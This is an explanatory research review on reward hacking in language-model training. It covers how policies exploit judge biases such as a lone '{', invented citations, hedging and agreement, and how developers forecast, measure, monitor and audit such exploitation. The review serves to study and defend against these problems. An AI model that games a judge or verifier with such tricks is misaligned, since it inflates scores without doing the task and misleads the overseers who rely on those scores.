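Genuine improvement can also hide the harm from exploitation. Suppose the harm in the simple model is only 0.05 and prevalence reaches its midpoint at step 50, when the policy is still learning quickly. The true reward then rises at every step but levels off at 0.15 instead of 0.20. Only a comparison with an unbiased run would reveal that the bias removed a quarter of the possible gain.

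In other cases, quality stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote its prompt to score better with a judge. One revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change the system's precision at identifying defects.

A measure of true quality can fail to show a large drop in accuracy. Sahoo and Shenk's true reward gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the policy was right on 50% of the 320 questions in their main test and wrong on 40%, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it was right on 7% and wrong on about 4%, for an average of 0.03. The average changed little even though the policy had almost stopped answering. This happened at least partly because its longer responses reached the length limit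 before the final line.

A benchmark may share the bias. The self-praise policy trained on VerInstruct had the lowest IFBench score but scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers. The policy trained without a bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also favors some of the habits the policies learned.

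## Predicting exploitation in real training runs

Suppose a developer is about to train a model against a judge and wants to know which of the judge's biases the policy will exploit, and how soon. Testbed results can answer this only if five assumptions hold:

- Someone can name the bias before training starts.
- Someone can also measure its strength, entanglement and feature cost by then.
- Natural biases behave like planted ones.
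- Results for one bias still hold when many biases act together.
- Results from small models and short runs carry over to large models and long runs.

### Naming the bias

OpenAI eventually removed its reward for creature words and filtered those words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff identified the reward as the cause. Employees noticed the model's tendency to mention goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's coding agent.

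Automated searches can find some biases earlier. The method in *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of responses with their scores from one reward model and proposed six possible biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning three reward models to resist such cues improved their results on two bias benchmarks, so at least some of the proposals were probably right. The method in *UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for features that separate chosen from rejected answers. Without being told what to look for, it found length and formatting effects that other researchers had documented.

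Even if a search recovers the known biases, we don't know how many unknown ones it misses. Biases towards rare features are the hardest to find. If 0.1% of responses have a feature, there is about a 90% chance that a sample of 100 responses includes none with that feature. A search using that sample would probably miss a bias towards the feature, but the policy could still find it over tens of thousands of training samples.

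A developer who already has a list of suspected biases can more easily find out which ones matter. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ranks attributes such as length and confidence by how strongly they affect a reward model's scores on a new set of prompts. The ranking doesn't require knowing which answers people prefer, but someone has to supply the list of attributes.

### Measuring the bonus with paired outputs

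The most direct way to measure a suspected bias is to score two versions of an answer that differ only in the feature. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used tests of this kind on five reward models:

- *Hedging.* They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. When the correct answer had this hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.
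- *Length.* They compared short and long correct solutions to maths problems with the same incorrect solution. An older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the older bias.
- *Position.* They moved the correct answer around a list of options. All five models had a position bias, with deviations of 2% to 28%.
- *Agreement.* They added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

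Both the size and the direction of a bias can therefore differ between reward models, so a developer can't infer either from an audit of a different one.

Many audits report how often the version with the feature wins, which gives the direction of a bias but not its strength. If two answers are otherwise identical, the one with the feature wins as reliably with a bonus of 0.01 as with a bonus of 0.5. To estimate α, we need the average difference in score between the two versions, which we can then compare with σ.

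This difference is the bonus minus any loss of quality that the judge notices, which more careful judges can estimate from the same pairs.

Paired outputs are designed to exclude entanglement, so the outside reward models in the experiments by Hahm and colleagues could score answers without the word "AI" higher in paired tests and still give higher average scores to the policy's answers that contained it. Developers therefore also need to compare the policy's own answers with and without the feature on each prompt.

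### Estimating how rare a hack is

Counting is enough to measure the prevalence of a feature that appears regularly in samples. If a hack appears in none of *n* answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million answers.

EleutherAI tried to avoid this cost with *importance sampling*, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects the count. The researchers trained a copy of their model to write exploits for coding problems. They took the opening words of the copy's reasoning and had the original model continue from there. Each successful exploit then counted in proportion to

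(probability of the opening under the original model) / (its probability under the copy).

An exploit that follows an opening 1,000 times more likely under the copy adds only a thousandth of a hack to the count.

They tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b while fine-tuning it on other kinds of exploit, and compared the estimates with direct counts.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
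|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were roughly 600 to 100,000 times too low. Later they exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a rate. The early estimates were too low because the copy's openings led towards deliberate cheating, a route to the hack that the model rarely took at first. Most early hacks seem to have been accidents. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the hacks came after reasoning with no words such as "exploit" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44.

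The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the first two or three checkpoints to predict which exploit types would later exceed a rate of 10%. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen type that exceeded 10% scores higher than a randomly chosen type that didn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. Ranking types by the trend gave an AUC of 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three, while ranking them by the probability of example exploits gave 0.50 and 0.45.

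EleutherAI warns that this was an easy test. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models it had not trained on exploits, and it used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The method also needs checkpoints from the run in question. So does the probe by Beigi and colleagues, which forecast later hacking better than the current hack rate did. Both methods can give warning of exploitation early in a run, but a developer can't use them to decide whether to start it.

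### Forecasting which loophole comes first

Lyu and colleagues made their forecasts before training, for judges with natural flaws. They measured two quantities for each of 14 tricks that can replace a solution to a maths problem. *Propensity* is how often the starting policy writes the trick, which they estimated from 4,000 answers. The *false-positive rate* is how often the judge accepts the trick as correct, which they measured on 471 problems. With 256 answers per training step, a trick's *exposure* is

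256 × propensity × false-positive rate,

or the number of rewarded tricks to expect per step at the start of training.

A policy exploited some trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The first trick to reach onset had the highest exposure in all 12. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest propensity in two.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether policies would exploit it. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The other had 93.3% accuracy and accepted "{" on 13% of problems, and policies exploited it in only one of three such runs.

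These runs were artificial in that tricks made up about a quarter of the examples used to fine-tune the policy beforehand. The researchers therefore did six more runs with only two tricks, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In each run, one trick had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. The researchers recorded their forecasts before training.

| Trick forecast to come first | Exposure | Exposure of the other trick | Forecast onset (90% range) | Actual onset |
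|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 3.33 | 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| Same | 3.37 | 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| "{" | 4.33 | 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| "{" | 4.55 | 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
| Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 3.23 | 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
| Same | 3.66 | 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

All six forecasts were right about which trick the policy would use, but they were less accurate about timing. Every onset fell within its forecast range, but the ranges are wide, with an upper end about 3.5 times the lower, and every policy was about a third faster than forecast. The forecasts came from a formula, fitted to the main runs, that puts onset at roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure. In the runs with fewer seeded examples, the policies sped up more quickly.

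Exposure also correctly predicted when exploitation would not occur. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs. The policy with no seeded examples wrote five tricks in 76,800 answers and exploited none. Its exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every trick.

A modest sample can therefore rule out a trick for a short run. If a trick is absent from 4,000 answers, its exposure is at most 0.19 with 95% confidence. The timing formula then predicts onset at about step 1,600 or later, which is well after a 300-step run ends but possibly within a 10,000-step run.

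Exposure failed on easy problems, where tricks with exposures of up to 9.4 never took off. It counts rewards without asking how much better a trick does than an ordinary answer. A second score includes this comparison:

propensity × (false-positive rate − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *q* is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. In the fifth run in the table, *q* was about 0.22. The trick that won had 2.3 times the exposure of the other but about six times its score on this measure. Over the core runs, the second score separated exploited from unexploited tricks with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure.

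### Natural and planted biases

The second score resembles the growth equations for a planted bias. The difference between the false-positive rate and *q* corresponds to the bonus minus the reward an honest attempt would have earned, and √(*q*(1 − *q*)) is the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward. The score's success suggests that a natural flaw that earns reward only some of the time can behave much like a fixed bonus of the same average size.

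This is good evidence, but only about the reward, because the judges' flaws were natural while the policies' habit of writing the tricks came from fine-tuning. The tricks are also unusually simple, since each one replaces the whole answer and the judge either accepts it or doesn't.

Biases towards style or agreement may be less like a constant bonus. Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias by deleting the direction in the reward model's internal activations that represents the feature. This substantially reduced the length and hedging biases, and reduced position bias in three models. It did not work for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. If a reward model can't easily separate agreement from correctness, the bonus for agreement probably varies from prompt to prompt, and a single value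 of α will describe it badly.

### When several biases act together

Predicting which exploit appears first gives little information about which one the policy ends up using. In three of the four low-share runs that seeded "{" or the claim about algorithms as the likely first exploit, the other trick reached onset 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300.

This happens because GRPO compares answers within a group. One judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. At first, the judge accepted about 22% of the policy's answers, so both tricks were far above average, and "{" spread first because it was more common. Once "{" filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards 69%, so only a trick that the judge accepted more often could gain, and "Thought process:" began to spread.

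Fixing one loophole may therefore delay exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one trick blocked, and the policy exploited another trick each time. In the two runs where they blocked the trick that had originally won, exploitation first began just 10 and 20 steps later than before. Their recorded forecasts of which trick would win instead were correct in three of the four runs.

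Removing a stylistic bias can have a similar effect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They tested penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four seeds each. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. With no penalty, both confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change.

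A likely reason is that hedges add tokens. At the highest penalty, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8, in addition to whatever the reward model already deducts for uncertainty.

Correlations between features suggest which features training might change, but they aren't enough to predict it reliably. In a separate set of 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had behaved badly, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. The training runs showed no significant change in sycophancy, although this difference suggests that a length penalty might increase it.

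This matters for forecasting because a developer might check a corrected judge on a fixed set of answers and conclude that it is safe. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere or lowers true quality, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set. In their proof, only the starting policy changes, while the reward model, the correction and the test answers stay the same, yet the results after training range from success to harm. The set can't show this difference because each policy then writes different answers.

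They also found this gap in practice. One published correction reduced the correlation between reward and length across a set of prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. The correlation within prompts is the one that affects GRPO and best-of-N.

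Their remedy is to optimise a policy against the corrected reward, using at least best-of-N or a short training run, and measure true quality along with several features, including length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend using at least two starting policies. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. Even a thorough test can't rule out a shift to a feature that nobody measured.

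### Forecasting the onset step with SimHack

If a developer can do some small training runs, a simulator can learn from them how hacking spreads. Deng and colleagues built one, SimHack, from 325 coding runs with two known loopholes. Because the initial hacking rate alone doesn't determine onset, the simulator also uses the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of samples per problem.

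SimHack keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the policy solves it, hacks it or does neither. Each simulated step works as follows:

1. It picks the problems that the planned run would use at that step and draws outcomes from their current probabilities.
2. It weights each outcome by its reward relative to the other outcomes for the same problem, as GRPO does.
3. It uses these weighted outcomes to change the log-odds of solving and hacking on every problem, including those it didn't draw.

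The learned part of the simulator is in the third step, which models how a hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely. The simulator estimates these influences from real runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of training steps at which hacking could begin, instead of a single step.

For the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B. They then forecast the median onset for eight recipes with Qwen3-4B, a model about seven times larger. Onset is the point at which at least half of the outputs are hacks. They compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each recipe.

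| Forecast | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The errors for individual recipes ranged from zero to 19%. SimHack's average error is 12.9% without the low-learning-rate recipe, which both methods forecast perfectly.

SimHack, though fitted to a smaller model, did better than real runs of the target recipe, partly because of how the comparison was designed. The five real runs had to forecast the recipe's other five. If one group happens to contain the early onsets, the other must contain the late ones, which exaggerates the error. For averages, the difference between the two groups is exactly twice the distance of either from the overall average. A forecast that matched all ten runs perfectly would therefore still have an error of about 12% on this test. SimHack did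 about as well as the test could measure, but its lead over five real runs would probably be smaller on fresh runs.

The rank correlation is useful in itself because developers often have to choose between recipes. The researchers designed several new orderings of the training problems, used SimHack to pick four, and trained on them. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings, and the share of problems solved without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms. But they had designed the new orderings to delay hacking, and the comparison doesn't include any that weren't selected, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from selecting with SimHack.

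Simulation also takes fairly little compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model took about 49, so a developer comparing dozens of recipes would save a lot of GPU time. However, the method also needs many samples from the larger model before training. In the main environment, the researchers drew 1,024 answers for each of 992 problems.

SimHack's main limitation is that it needs earlier runs with the same loophole and the same pool of problems, and a detector that labels every hack. It suits a developer who knows about a loophole but can't close it, and it can't forecast the spread of a bias that nobody has noticed.

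### Larger models and longer runs

SimHack's transfer from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is the best evidence that results can scale, but both models belong to the Qwen3 family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes large differences between families. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits, then tested them on new kinds of exploits. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35%. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used them about 25% of the time, and Qwen less than 5%.

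Whether a model learns to hack depends on the environment as well as the model family. In EleutherAI's reinforcement learning experiments, Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to. But the smaller Qwen3 models in SimHack's environments regularly learned to hack in most of their outputs. A developer therefore can't assume that a model family is safe because it resisted one set of loopholes.

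Larger judges aren't always safer either. In the audits by Lyu and colleagues, a judge with 27 billion parameters accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 1.5% of problems. Another, with 35 billion, rejected nearly all the tricks but accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems.

Longer runs give rare features more time to emerge, but we have little evidence about how much time they need. For the policy with no seeded examples, the timing formula predicts that exploitation would begin at about 11,000 steps if the judge accepts every trick. This prediction is an extrapolation to an exposure about 70 times lower than the lowest used to fit the formula.

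The figure of 280 steps divided by exposure applies only to runs with a similar batch size and learning rate. Increasing the batch from 256 answers to 25,600 would multiply the exposure by 100, so the formula would predict onset about 100 times sooner. The larger batch does make a rare trick more likely to appear at all, but the trick would still make up the same share of the batch, so each update would not favour it any more strongly.

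### Errors that training records can't reveal

If forecasts are this uncertain, a developer may prefer to start the run and watch for trouble, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that this requires information beyond the training record. Two versions of a task can have the same automatic checker even though it accepts only correct answers in one version and some wrong answers in the other. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the policy receives the same updates and the training records differ only by chance. A monitor that uses only the training record will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both versions.

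Similar reasoning shows that no monitor can guarantee the right label for a particular accepted answer, even if someone knows that the policy is hacking. It also shows that no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers, because swapping the labels "hack" and "correct" would leave the record unchanged but reverse the adjustment's effect.

These proofs cover every definition of correctness that fits the checker's rewards, including absurd ones. In practice, people know that "{" doesn't solve a maths problem, so a monitor that flags it can work well. That knowledge comes from outside the record. For example, the record can show that self-praise is spreading, but a person has to judge that it isn't an improvement.

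Audits, in which a person or a more reliable checker labels some of the accepted answers, supply this missing information. Even a small audit can help. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 300.

The paper also uses audits to change the training. Its method finds the change to the policy that would make the audited hacks less likely, removes the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and adds the rest to the normal update. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so making hacks less likely without changing the acceptance rate makes correct answers more likely.

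An experiment tested this on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits, with a checker that verified only the last two. After training with ordinary GRPO, 2.2% of the model's answers on test prompts were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised this to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

This is an impressive recovery under favourable conditions. The audits were always right, and each prompt offered the same simple hack, so a few examples could be enough to set the direction of the update. With many different hacks, a partial audit could miss the rare ones. The guarantee also requires the correction to outweigh the growth that hack bias and leakage cause.

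### Ranking three biases

Even without a reliable onset step, a developer can decide which biases to deal with first. Suppose that a judge scores answers to medical questions from 0 to 1, and the planned run has 300 steps with 256 answers each. The developer suspects three biases and measures them before training:

| Feature | Starting prevalence | Judge's bonus in paired outputs | Judge's gap between sampled answers | True quality lost |
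|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing summary | 10% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Claim of certainty | 1% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Invented citation | 0.01% | 0.30 | Too rare to measure | 0.30 |

Better answers tend to have closing summaries, so the gap for summaries is larger than their bonus. The gap predicts how a feature will start to spread better than the bonus does. For invented citations, the developer has to use the bonus instead.

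The growth equations then give the time each feature takes to reach half of the answers. The next table expresses these times as multiples of the time for closing summaries:

| Feature | Constant-rate growth | Plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Closing summary | 1 | 1 |
| Claim of certainty | 1.05 | 4 |
| Invented citation | 1.4 | 250 |

Both columns give the same order but very different ratios. The developer can therefore expect invented citations to spread last, but can't tell how much later. The order of the other two is less certain because they nearly tie under constant-rate growth. The timing formula from the maths runs fits plain gradient ascent better, which makes closing summaries more likely to spread first.

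The starting rate of invented citations is uncertain. If the developer found two in 20,000 answers, the true rate could be between about 0.001% and 0.036%. At the measured rate of 0.01%, the run would produce about eight invented citations. That is close to the five tricks in the run without seeded examples, so the policy is unlikely to exploit the reward within 300 steps.

The developer can use the values in the last column of the first table, as well as their order, because they were measured directly. Adding a claim of certainty to a current answer lowers its true quality by about 0.10, ten times as much as adding a summary does. These values were measured on the starting policy's answers, though, and could change as the policy learns.

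For this run, the developer should deal with claims of certainty first, because they could plausibly spread within 300 steps and would do real damage. Closing summaries will probably spread sooner but do very little harm. Invented citations come second, because they would do the most harm but are unlikely to spread that soon. They would come first in a run of many thousands of steps, or if the fine-tuning data contained even a small share of them.
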